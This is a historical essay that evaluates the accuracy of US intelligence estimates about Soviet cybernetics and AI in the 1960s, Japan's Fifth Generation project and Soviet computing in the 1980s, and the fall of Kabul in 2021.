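The CIA's estimates from the 1960s are easier to check than recent ones because historians have had decades to establish what happened. The agency followed Soviet AI as part of a larger subject called cybernetics, and it released two of its main reports in 2018. Its forecast about Soviet theory was probably right, but its reports on a nationwide Soviet computer network were badly wrong, largely because analysts mistook Soviet scientists' hopes for government policy.

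### What cybernetics meant in the Soviet Union

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself. The Soviet press attacked cybernetics as an American invention, and a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still defined it as a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1954, the year after Stalin died (Peters, *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, 2012). By the early 1960s Soviet scientists and officials were promoting it as a way to build communism.

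By then "cybernetics" covered far more than Wiener had meant. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, explains in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that it came to include all sorts of mathematical models and computer simulations. Scholars whose fields had suffered under Stalin went back to work under the new label, with genetics becoming "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics becoming "economic cybernetics". Cybernetics also included research on thinking machines.

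The boldest proposal was to run the whole planned economy as a feedback system. Regional computer centres would collect economic data, and a network would join them into a single automated management system. In October 1961 the Cybernetics Council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published the book *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for a Communist Party congress. The congress adopted a programme that listed cybernetics among the sciences expected to help build a communist economy.

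Americans worried that it might work. One American reviewer of the book suggested that cybernetics was among the weapons Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had in mind when he threatened to "bury" the West. The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. Its task force warned that automation could raise Soviet productivity enough to disrupt world markets. In August 1961 another group of CIA researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic methods for "the shaping of society as a whole". The main fear was that a planned economy would outperform the American one, and AI mattered mostly as a way to achieve this.

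### John Ford's warning and Kennedy's panel

On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the CIA task force, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. He said the Soviet Union was committed to a "fundamentally cybernetic strategy" and that this was a serious threat to the West. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the briefing. Two days later Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen and the CIA took no official position on Soviet cybernetics, so his warning doesn't count as an agency estimate, although those who received it presumably knew he worked for the CIA.

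Schlesinger's version was more alarming. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, he wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries under "closed-loop, feedback control employing self-teaching computers". In closed-loop control, a computer measures a process and adjusts it automatically. Schlesinger concluded that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". The passages of Ford's summary that Gerovitch quotes mention neither 1970 nor self-teaching computers, so Schlesinger may have added both.

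In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel to compare Soviet and American work. Its members included the economist Kenneth Arrow, the mathematician John Tukey and the psychologist George Miller. They met several times in 1963, but Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study.

Arrow had made up his mind before the panel existed. In a letter of 1 November 1962, he wrote that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research (mathematical analysis of how to run a business or an army) that American corporations were already doing. The Soviets were collecting a lot of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it. He could make this comparison because he knew what American companies did.

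The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who also took part in the panel's work, recalled in a 1991 memoir that the CIA had given Kennedy a thick report about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics, and that the panel called it "a fairy story". He wrote that the panel could have won years of funding for American AI research by declaring the threat real. The panel's verdict deserves some extra weight because it went against the panel's own interests, though Simon was writing almost 30 years later. The verdict did not cover the CIA's report on Soviet AI, which came out a year after the panel stopped meeting and made much narrower claims.

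Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. He would have seen only a small part of the country, but his hosts had good reason to show him their best factories.

### The 1964 report on Soviet AI

In September 1964, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence issued a paper devoted to AI, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (CIA, 1964). It was a single agency's assessment, not a National Intelligence Estimate. Its key judgements were that Soviet research in both theory and hardware was "about as advanced" as American research and would advance at an equal or faster rate. The paper called significant theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable" and said Soviet engineers would "probably" be able to build the equipment once theories became designs.

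The forecast about theory gave a deadline and a likelihood, "highly probable", which current US intelligence standards define as 80–95%. Its weakness is that the analysts did not define "significant".

The analysts knew that the two countries were hard to compare because AI researchers belonged to rival schools with no agreed standards. An American who found no Soviet work on a favourite approach would rate the Soviets poorly, while an opponent of that approach would credit them with avoiding a dead end. The analysts therefore compared the two sides problem by problem. They found that Soviet work compared well with American work on searching for solutions, recognising patterns and learning from examples. Neither side had made much progress on planning or on forming general rules from experience.

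This was a sensible way around the rivalry, but it mostly showed that both countries were working on the same problems. The analysts had no common test for measuring a capability gap.

They did have some experimental results. Mark Ayzerman, at the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, was teaching a machine to read handwritten digits without telling it what features to look for. He started from a colleague's idea that if each image is a point in a space with many dimensions, images of the same digit lie close together. One of his methods surrounded every training example with a "potential" that was highest at the example itself and fell with distance. In modern notation, the total potential of digit $c$ at a new image $x$ is

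$$\Phi_c(x)=\sum_{i \in c} K(x,x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training examples of that digit and $K$ shrinks as $x$ moves away from $x_i$. The machine chose the digit with the highest total.

The machine was trained on ten examples each of five digits and made no mistakes on 150 test images of each. With all ten digits, it got 85% right. An older method, which separated the examples with randomly placed planes, scored 83–89% on five digits and needed four times as many training examples. The CIA noted that an American device for identifying sonar contacts used a very similar technique. But Ayzerman had chosen his own test images, so nobody could tell from his scores whether the Soviet machine was better or worse than American ones.

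### The evidence behind the 1964 judgements

The analysts relied mainly on open Soviet literature available by 1 May 1964, and listed 86 references. Much of this was technical work by serious scientists, but some of it was weaker. For example, a machine in Kiev had reportedly failed to recognise only two of 35,000 typed digits, and the references given were a Ukrainian newspaper and a paper by people who had worked on the machine.

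Analysts also knew that they were missing much of the Soviet work. A significant part of the research on learning systems had apparently not been published, and they had only the titles of several conference papers. The unseen work might have been better than the published work, or it might have contained little of value.

In the body of the paper, the CIA wrote that in 1961 the Soviets were two to three years behind the United States in self-organising systems, which are machines that change their own structure as they learn. The analysts had compared papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with those from a 1959 American conference and found similar topics and a similar level. The conclusions omitted this qualification, so an official who saw only the first page would have read that the two countries were equal.

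The paper's scope also made the Soviet Union look stronger. It left out conventional uses of digital computers because its writers expected future AI to need other kinds of hardware, perhaps modelled on the brain. AI instead came to rely overwhelmingly on digital computers, which the Soviet Union was very short of.

### Soviet learning theory after 1964

The forecast that significant theory would appear within five years came true. In its 1966 report, *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965*, the CIA said Ayzerman's potential functions were probably the main Soviet mathematical contribution to teaching machines to classify. By then Ayzerman and his colleagues Emmanuil Braverman and Lev Rozonoer had shown how a machine could learn, one example at a time, the probability that an object belonged to a given class. In 1965 Yakov Tsypkin found that their method was closely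 related to stochastic approximation, an established family of methods for estimating an unknown quantity step by step from noisy measurements.

The CIA was assessing its own forecast here, so later history is better evidence. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked at Ayzerman's institute, published conditions under which a machine's error rate on its training examples reliably approaches its error rate on new ones. That result became a foundation of statistical learning theory. In 1992 Vapnik and two colleagues in the United States drew on the mathematics of potential functions in work that led to support vector machines, which were for years among the most widely used machine learning methods.

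The forecast was still fairly easy to get right, because the CIA did not specify what the Soviets would achieve, and a large country with excellent mathematicians and official backing was likely to produce something significant in five years.

The judgement that the two countries were level is harder to defend across the whole field. The 1966 report described the Soviets as latecomers to heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to search for solutions and was then a leading American approach to AI. Soviet methods were similar to American ones and based on them. Yet two years earlier the agency had said that Soviet research on search compared well with American work. The CIA found a similar split in switching theory, the mathematics behind logic circuits, where an American review put the Soviets behind overall but ahead on several specific problems.

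The forecast of equal or faster Soviet progress was badly timed. The analysts attributed the apparent Soviet speed to generous state support, but from 1963 the Pentagon's research agency funded AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so generously that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, remembered having more money than he could spend.

### The national computer network

The CIA's claims about a network were more specific and much less accurate. In February 1964 it sent about a hundred people across the American government a secret report on Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net". According to the report, architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the net's centre on a chosen site in Moscow. A January 1965 report described "satellite" computer centres that would pass results to one another and to a central computer, with regional links in place by 1967.

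The 1966 report called the network the most significant planned application of cybernetics that the Soviets had discussed in 1965. It counted 350 computer centres that "might become nodes", up from 240 a year earlier. According to a footnote, the extra 110 were "built or identified" during the year, so some of them may have been older centres that analysts had only just found.

That report was more careful than its critics suggest. Gerovitch cites the 350 centres as an example of wild overestimation, but the analysts also wrote that the Soviets were "still at an early stage". They attributed the country's weakness in computing to poor production technology and expected its best new machine, the BESM-6, to take some years to become widely available. Even that forecast was optimistic, as Soviet factories made only about 350 BESM-6s over the next two decades. Elsewhere in the report, though,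 the analysts listed the network among systems "under construction" and wrote of the time "when" the centres would be tied together.

According to Gerovitch, the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to design the economic management system, had no building of its own. Its staff worked in a few crowded rooms without a computer. In 1967 it received its first machine, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, and had to install it in a local high school. The machine was so limited that, to run some experiments, the institute linked it to a BESM-6 at its Leningrad branch, forming its first computer network.

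Other organisations were also short of machines. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. Computer centres rarely had more than one machine, were not networked, and did not want to share with outsiders. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers and the United States had 62,500. According to Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Soviet scientists and officials tried repeatedly between 1959 and 1989 to build a nationwide network but always failed. The American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969.

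The claim about the Moscow site may have been accurate. The institute got a new building after more than ten years of construction, so architects could well have been working on it in 1964. If so, the error was to treat their drawings as a sign that the network was close. The failure also applies only to the civilian network, because the Soviet Ministry of Defence was building its own.

| Claim | Outcome | Score |
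|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger, October 1962: self-teaching computers may control whole industries by 1970 | Nothing close to this happened | Wrong, though hedged with "may"; not a CIA estimate |
| CIA, February 1964: planners are designing the network's Moscow centre | The institute waited until the mid-1970s for a building | Possibly true, but misleading |
| CIA, September 1964: Soviet AI is about level with American AI | Strong in pattern recognition, behind in heuristic programming | Too favourable overall |
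| Same report: progress will be equal or faster | American funding and computing grew quickly | Doubtful |
| Same report: significant theory within five years is highly probable | Important results in learning theory by 1968 | Right, but easy |
| Same report: engineers can probably build the equipment | They built working devices but few computers | Partly right |
| CIA, January 1965: regional links between centres by 1967 | The lead institute got its first computer that year | Wrong |
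| CIA, October 1966: 350 centres might become nodes | The national network never existed | Too vague to score |

Eight claims are too few to measure calibration, but accuracy differed by subject. The analysts did best on mathematics, where the published paper is itself the achievement and an expert can check it. They did worst on the network, where publications described something that others would have to fund and build.

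### Enthusiasts, ministries and the missing policy

Gerovitch argues that the CIA mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy, and the 1966 report supports this. It opens by stating that in 1961 the Party decided to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy. The Party had praised cybernetics in its programme, but officials remained sceptical about using it to reform economic management. The CIA also described the Cybernetics Council, the chief promoter of cybernetics, as supervising a national programme. The council's chairman, Aksel Berg, was promising in 1962 that "cybernetic machines" would solve the problem of planning.

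The size of the programme was misleading too. The CIA reported that the number of institutes devoted to cybernetics had roughly doubled in 1965, but by its own account the new ones in Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centres. In its 1964 report, the CIA took the unusual freedom of debate about AI as proof that the regime valued the research. Gerovitch's history suggests another explanation, that scientists had adopted the label of cybernetics to gain room for ideas that Stalin's regime had suppressed. Both explanations could be true, but only the CIA's would suggest that the state was about to pay for a network.

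Soviet publications could also make the country's computing look weaker than it was. Nautilus reports that in the early 1950s, Soviet computer specialists paid lip service to the campaign against cybernetics while secret programmes were building large computers for military calculations. One of them, the Strela, helped design the hydrogen bomb. An analyst relying on the Soviet press would have underestimated Soviet computing in 1953 but overestimated it a decade later.

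Better evidence was available by 1965. Americans who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control that September had the impression that most computer control was still being planned or in limited use. Computers processed and displayed data to help human operators but did not yet run closed control loops. The Americans' account was almost a direct answer to Schlesinger's memo. The CIA included it in the 1966 report but still concluded that Soviet efforts to realise the potential of cybernetics had accelerated markedly.

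The CIA noticed some resistance among social scientists. Its analysts saw signs that the Party was worried about their reluctance to use cybernetic methods, and attributed that reluctance to inability or to fear left over from the years when cybernetics was officially a pseudoscience. The more serious opponents were government officials, because computerised planning threatened to take decisions away from them. According to Gerovitch, agencies at every level slowed the reform with repeated reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped. Without the reform, the network had no clear purpose.

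Technical journals were a poor source for estimating whether the network would survive this opposition. The obstacles that Gerovitch describes were inside the Soviet system, so American countermeasures do not explain the failure. In the mid-1960s the economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open its network to civilian use. The ministry refused. It was getting all the money it asked for while the economists were getting none, and it expected that neither would get any if they cooperated.

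## The 1980s: Japan's Fifth Generation project and Soviet computing

In the early 1980s, American intelligence agencies were watching Japan, which had announced that it would build intelligent computers within ten years, and the Soviet Union, whose factories were mostly copying American machines. The CIA's forecast about Japan is still secret, so only outsiders' forecasts can be checked. The American estimates of Soviet computing are public, and they were far more accurate than the CIA's reports of the 1960s, largely because analysts now counted delivered machines instead of planned ones.

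### The Fifth Generation project

Japan announced its "Fifth Generation Computer Systems" project in October 1981, according to Warren's *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982). The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year project. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* put the government's commitment at $450 million. In 1983 about three dozen scientists were working on it in a Tokyo skyscraper under Kazuhiro Fuchi, an electronics engineer.

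The Japanese based their design on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the machine can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Difficult problems need enormous numbers of these steps, called logical inferences, so the planned machines would have many processors making inferences in parallel.

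The Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo with charts on the Japanese plans, lists targets that were unusually specific for an AI project. Within ten years, a translation system was to handle 100,000 words with 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to people, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation. Consultation systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis were to apply at least 10,000 rules and understand speech. The hardware was to make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second, with each inference equivalent to 100 to 1,000 ordinary computer instructions.

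From 1982 to 1989, Japan ran a separate $200 million project to build very fast computers for scientific calculation. American officials often discussed it together with the Fifth Generation project, and some of their papers refer to a "fifth generation supercomputer". This made forecasts of "success" ambiguous, because a country could build the world's fastest calculating machine without making any progress on machines that understand language.

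### What the agencies told the White House

On 24 January 1983 a committee of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy met to discuss supercomputers but could not agree on what to do. Two days later the Intelligence Community Staff, which helped the Director of Central Intelligence coordinate the agencies, sent seven questions to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. In the last question, the staff asked for their opinion of Japan's "probable success" and the basis for it.

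The staff attributed the questions to Douglas Pewitt, an assistant director of the White House office. But Pewitt's memo of 25 January has only three questions, all about what the American government should do. The request for a forecast may have come up in the meeting, or the staff may have added it. Either way, it was a small part of a discussion about what America should buy and fund.

The staff attached 20 charts on the Japanese plans. Many carry the mark of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and several cite computer magazines as their source. The agencies could add secret information, but they started from a published description of the project.

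The CIA has released its answers to the first six questions. It had no supercomputer and no firm plans to get one. It generally avoided foreign computers for security reasons, so a Japanese victory would have affected it mainly by putting American suppliers out of business. For Japan's chances of success, the agency referred to an attachment by its Office of Global Issues, but the release does not include it. Another file includes the office's covering memo, but the CIA has withheld the 26 pages that follow it. The memo promised a longer assessment of Japanese supercomputers within a few months.

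In March the Intelligence Community Staff asked permission to present its own recommendations. It wanted the director to support a federal role in "stimulating, partially funding and guiding" American companies as they developed the next supercomputers. The staff officer who wrote the covering memo called the tone "forceful" and thought it was warranted. The released slides give reasons the machines mattered, such as their use in breaking codes and designing nuclear weapons, but pages are missing from the part about Japan's industry. In the pages available, the case rests on how much America would lose if Japan won, and nothing addresses how likely that was. A strong response could have made sense even if a Japanese win was unlikely, but the agencies were also major users of these computers and stood to benefit from the spending they proposed.

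Robert Cooper, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was much less worried. In a February 1983 letter, he wrote that Japan could take over the whole supercomputer market and "it would affect the Defense Research community not at all". The staff officer told the Director of Central Intelligence, "I cannot support his views and in fact I cannot even explain them."

Cooper had in fact explained them at some length. Defence laboratories had bought almost no supercomputers, because the machines cost tens of millions of dollars, the purchasing rules were onerous and the laboratories had lost many of the people who could program them. He made an exception for the intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons designers, the users the staff had most in mind. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the memo suggests.

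Cooper did not dismiss AI either. DARPA's official reply, which he also signed, said the Pentagon expected to need a new kind of very fast machine that relied on AI, and that industry did not yet know how to build one. Cooper himself advised letting plans develop for a year or so. Later in 1983, DARPA began Strategic Computing, a large programme of AI research with military goals.

The other replies were also mainly about policy. The Department of Energy wanted machines 200 times as powerful as existing ones by 1989, and doubted that small American manufacturers could compete in the long run with government-subsidized foreign companies. The weather agency asked whether shutting out Japanese machines would reduce competition and raise prices. None of these points was a forecast of whether the Fifth Generation project would work.

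### Outside forecasts and the project's outcome

*Japanese supercomputer technology* (1982), an article in Science from Los Alamos, judged that both Japanese projects were likely to succeed. It warned that American military and economic research might come to depend on foreign supercomputers. The article says that scientists from Los Alamos and the Livermore laboratory visited several Japanese manufacturers in February 1982, partly to assess their technology and partly to tell them what machines the Department of Energy needed. Such visits provided good evidence about electronics but weak evidence about whether a computer would understand speech in ten years, because no manufacturer knew.

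The agencies' charts also came from Los Alamos. If the withheld CIA paper contained the same optimistic view, that might be only because both relied on the same laboratory.

In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed a book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America was in deep trouble unless it organised an effort like Japan's. McCarthy thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted that computing would shift to the intelligent use of knowledge within ten years, because some of the goals, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

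McCarthy had also visited the project and asked who was working on common sense. He was told "no-one". The staff were engineers under 35, on loan from computer companies for three years, and McCarthy doubted that this arrangement suited the problem.

The project's main ten-year programme ended in 1992. Its engineers had built several parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, and programs to run on them, but not the cheap, accurate translator or the general consultation systems in the original plan. Ordinary computers had become so fast that few customers wanted special hardware for logic. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls the project a commercial failure but credits it with significant advances in concurrent logic programming, in which many logical steps run at the same time.

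McCarthy was right about both the machines and the intelligence. The Los Alamos forecast was wrong about the Fifth Generation but more accurate about calculating machines. In 1993 a Fujitsu computer, the Numerical Wind Tunnel, became the fastest in the world, but American weapons laboratories never came to depend on Japanese supercomputers. American government spending may have helped prevent that, so the warning about dependence is harder to judge than the forecast.

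McCarthy's best evidence was public. The project held open conferences in English and welcomed foreign scientists, so an agency could have learned the same thing by sending someone who knew which problems were unsolved. One correct forecast does not prove that McCarthy was reliable, and he gave no percentages. But he separated the engineering problems from those that required new scientific discoveries, which was a better method than asking whether "the Japanese" would succeed.

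### Measuring the Soviet gap by first deliveries

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret report subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", covered general-purpose computers and used information available by November 1984. Its analysts compared the year in which a type of product was first delivered in the United States with the year in which the Soviet equivalent was first delivered. If $S$ is the Soviet year and $U$ the American one, the lag is

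$$\text{lag} = S - U$$

The method worked unusually well because Soviet engineers copied so many American products. The Soviet bloc's Ryad mainframes followed IBM's designs, and the first Soviet models arrived seven to eight years after IBM's. If a Soviet machine had been designed to run IBM's software, analysts did not need to decide which IBM computer to compare it with. This was a great improvement on 1964, when the CIA had no common test for comparing the two countries' AI.

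NIE 11-12-83, on Soviet military technology, had also put figures on some of these gaps. The table compares the two.

| Technology | American lead in NIE 11-12-83 | American lead in the 1985 CIA report |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | 3–5 years | Microprocessors 4–6 years; memory chips 3–5 years |
| Minicomputers | No separate figure | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | No separate figure | 7–8 years |
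| Supercomputers | No separate figure | At least 9 years, with no Soviet machine expected before 1985 |
| Storage and other peripherals | 15 years | About 10 years for fast magnetic disks |
| Software | 10 years | 5–10 years |

A gap measured by first deliveries leaves out how many machines a country makes and how well they work. The CIA thought that including quantity, quality and value for money would widen the mainframe gap by about four years. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

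A lag measured at delivery can also go out of date. Suppose an American machine appeared in 1972 and its Soviet copy in 1979, a lag of seven years. If Soviet factories had delivered nothing better by 1984, their best machine would be 12 years behind, although the recorded lag would still be seven. Anyone estimating a technology gap today has to decide whether they mean the lag at delivery or the current one.

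The evidence was better than in the 1960s, though still mostly indirect. Analysts used Soviet catalogues, export brochures, trade fair exhibits and reports from people with access to the factories. An American company had examined a Soviet microprocessor in 1978 and found that Soviet engineers could produce their own designs. Analysts were also more sceptical of Soviet claims. They preferred a figure of 215,000 operations per second for one minicomputer to the 800,000 that open publications often quoted, and they warned that nobody had confirmed the mainframe figures by getting access to a machine.

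Almost all of this concerned civilian computers. The CIA believed they were a fair guide to military computers but admitted it was difficult to say how much the lag had harmed Soviet weapons. Soviet missiles carried three computers in case one failed, while American Minuteman missiles carried one. Individual Soviet computers had failed in flight tests, but the analysts knew of no test that had failed as a result.

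### Why the CIA expected the gap to widen

The 1985 report attributed the lag mainly to Soviet institutions. Central planning was too rigid for an industry whose designs changed constantly. Factories put quotas ahead of quality, and their managers had little to gain from risking a new product. Design institutes handed over computer designs that factories had to rework before production. Because of secrecy, teams unknowingly duplicated each other's work, and officials feared that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information.

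The Soviet Union bought a complete factory for Yerevan from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976, the same year they stopped making such memory themselves. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

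The CIA's analysts had trusted official Soviet enthusiasm in the 1960s, but now they asked whether the Soviet bureaucracy could turn designs into products. They thought it probably couldn't fix its well-known problems in the foreseeable future, and they expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986.

That forecast was bolder than it looks. If a country never loses a technology, its lag can grow by at most one year per year, and grows that fast only if the country makes no progress. The end of 1986 was only about two years after the analysts' information ended, so a three-year increase was possible only if they were counting from older Soviet deliveries or including the gap in quality and quantity. Elsewhere they described the expected increase over the rest of the decade as slight.

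The analysts also saw an "about even" chance that Soviet scientists would make a major breakthrough in a field where they were investing heavily, such as computing or storing data with light. Such a breakthrough might help them overcome some of their weaknesses in areas like missile defence. The analysts gave a probability, which no one has released for Japan, but they set no deadline and did not define a breakthrough, so people could have disagreed about whether the forecast came true.

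### The narrowing lead in NIE 11-12-83

NIE 11-12-83 appears to support the opposite conclusion. In its summary volume, included in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had "narrowed the US lead in nearly all key technologies". They put the overall gap at about five years and expected it to narrow further.

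The difference is mostly in scope. The NIE covered everything from chemical weapons and lasers to submarines, and the agencies treated computing as a major exception. They put the Soviet lag in computer technologies at five to 15 years and thought it might be growing. They believed the lag in microelectronics had shrunk from between 10 and 12 years in the mid-1970s to perhaps three to five. But, like the CIA in 1985, they did not expect Soviet microelectronics or computers to keep up with Western ones from then on.

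An official who remembered only the overall five-year gap could have been badly misled, because that figure combined fields in which the Soviet Union was ahead with others in which it was 15 years behind. The agencies also noted that some technologies, such as microelectronics, affected far more future weapons than others.

The estimate also distinguished between having a technology and putting it into service. On average, the Soviet military moved computer technology into deployed systems about six years faster than the American military did, so a ten-year Soviet lag in the technology would become roughly a four-year lag in deployed systems.

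This NIE included a table, unusual for such estimates, showing whether America or the Soviet Union was ahead in each field. The agencies consulted American experts on microelectronics, computing, navigation and lasers, and relied on their own analysts for the rest. They admitted that they had not studied how American technology would advance. This was a serious weakness in their forecast that the gap would narrow, because the gap depended as much on American progress as on Soviet progress.

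### How the Soviet forecasts turned out

The CIA's short-term forecasts were mostly right. It expected the Soviet Union to build its first supercomputer, probably the Elbrus-2, within about three years. The Elbrus-2 went into production in the mid-1980s. Its claimed speed of roughly 125 million operations per second put it in the same class as the American Cray-1 of 1976, which implies a lag of about nine years. The CIA also correctly forecast that Ryad-3 mainframes would enter production, but this was easy to predict because its analysts believed the first model was already being made. They expected a 32-bit minicomputer by the end of 1985 in one passage and within three years in another. The best-known Soviet copy of such a machine, the SM-1700, seems to have entered production around 1987, too late for the first deadline but in time for the second.

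There is less evidence on whether the gap was widening. In November 1986 the Director of Central Intelligence sponsored a conference of experts from universities, business and government. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) records their view that Soviet information technology was five to 10 years behind the West, or more. This estimate is consistent with the 1985 report, but the range is too wide to show whether the gap had grown by a year or two. The conference was also only partly independent, because CIA staff wrote up its findings and one participant had been the intelligence agencies' senior officer for science and technology.

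The direction of the forecast was probably right. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had no computer industry that could compete with those of the United States or Japan. The conference report also noted that dense modern chips were hard to copy by taking them apart, so the method that had kept Soviet engineers within a few years of the West was becoming less useful.

Nothing suggests that Soviet scientists made the optical breakthrough, and computers everywhere continued to use electronic processors. The CIA's even odds on the breakthrough would get a Brier score of 0.25. The agencies did better in the NIE, where they thought there was a low chance that a surprise advance would lead to a revolutionary new threat within ten years, although they named optical processing among their greatest concerns. The two judgements do not strictly contradict each other, because a breakthrough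 could have helped Soviet computing without revolutionising Soviet weapons.

The CIA's own retrospective does not settle how accurate the agency's estimates of Soviet computing were. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Smith argues that the agency had major successes, but his detailed examples are missiles, radars and air defences. Satellites and intercepted signals were very useful for studying those systems but could reveal much less about a computer's design or a factory's failure rate. Smith also notes that many of the reports needed for a final judgement are still classified.

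The agencies' longer forecasts failed because of the Soviet Union's political collapse, which had little to do with computers. In the NIE they correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would not overtake America in military technology by the 1990s, but they also expected the gap to narrow so much that many weapons introduced in the late 1990s would be nearly comparable. The experts at the 1986 conference predicted that Soviet information technology would still be five to 10 years behind in 1995, and that the country would not become more pluralistic. The Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power in 1990, and by 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

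The agencies had considered whether economic trouble might reduce Soviet spending on weapons research. They wrote in the NIE that worsening conditions would surely increase pressure on military budgets, but that the Soviet Union would "almost certainly" maintain its high level of commitment. On the modern American scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99%. In January 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a 14% cut in military spending, and after 1991 Russia's funding for weapons research collapsed. Scored at 95%, the forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.90, close to the worst possible.

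## Estimates of whether a contested effort will last: Kabul in 2021 and Kyiv in 2022

The forecast that Moscow would keep up its weapons research was an estimate of whether an effort would last. Few public estimates of this kind are about AI, and two of the best-documented recent ones are about governments at war. In 2021 American intelligence agencies expected the Afghan government to last longer than it did. In 2022 American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days of a Russian invasion, but the city held.

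### Why durability is hard to judge

Analysts can count an army's tanks or a laboratory's computers, but whether either will keep going under pressure also depends on its people's will to continue, on who leads and pays them, and on whether foreign allies keep helping.

The things a government needs to survive affect one another. Suppose it needs its army, its money, its leader and its main ally, and an analyst gives each a 90% chance of lasting a year. If the four are independent, the chance of keeping them all is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If losing one means losing all of them, because the ally pays the army and the leader would flee without it, the chance is 90%. An analyst can therefore estimate each chance correctly and still be far off about whether the government will last.

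People's expectations matter too, since few soldiers want to be the last ones fighting. In June 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Afghan politicians and tribal elders were negotiating the surrender of government troops, many of whom had gone unpaid for months. The troops handed over armoured vehicles and artillery in exchange for safe passage, and each surrender gave the next garrison less reason to hold out.

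An estimate can also influence the outcome it predicts. TRT World's opinion article *The CIA's Afghanistan assessment risks becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2021) raised this worry after a pessimistic American forecast became public. Soldiers who hear that their main ally expects them to lose have one more reason to give up. It would be very hard to show that this happened in Afghanistan, because soldiers there had many other reasons to give up.

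### How long Kabul would hold

In February 2020 President Trump agreed with the Taliban to withdraw American troops by May 2021. That April the CIA's "Red Cell", which writes alternative assessments, issued a report titled "How Afghanistan Collapses After U.S. Pullout". It projected that President Ashraf Ghani's government would fall once American troops and money were gone. Wall Street Journal reporters later reviewed the titles, dates and summaries of nearly two dozen reports, including this one, for an article that Fox News republished.

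The public threat assessment of 9 April 2021, quoted by Janes, was milder. The agencies wrote that the government would "struggle to hold the Taliban at bay" if the coalition withdrew its support. Five days later President Biden announced that all American troops would leave by 11 September. The table shows the main estimates of what would follow.

| When | Whose estimate | Forecast | Implied date of collapse |
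|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2021 | American officials | Government could last two years after withdrawal | September 2023 |
| Late April | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Afghan forces "likely to hold Kabul" | None given |
| 17 May | CIA | Government falls by the end of the year | December 2021 at the latest |
| June | The agencies jointly | Government could collapse six to 12 months after withdrawal | March to September 2022 |
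| 7 July | DIA | Government will hold Kabul | None given |
| 11 August (reported) | Unnamed US intelligence assessment | Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 | About 9 November 2021 |

The two-year figure comes from The New Arab's *Afghan government may collapse 'in six months' if US troops withdraw*. The range for June comes from The Hill's *Intel analysis*, which adds that some officials thought three months was possible. Reuters' *Taliban could take over Kabul in 90 days* (2021) reported the last estimate. Other assessments that week gave different timelines, including one that the Taliban could isolate the city in 30 to 60 days, reported in Starr, Atwood and Hansler's *Intelligence assessments warn Afghan capital could be cut off and collapse*.

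Kabul fell on 15 August, four days after the Reuters report and about two weeks before the last American troops left. Even the most pessimistic date in the June joint estimate was almost seven months too late. The agencies had shortened their forecasts a great deal by August, but not fast enough to keep up with the government's collapse.

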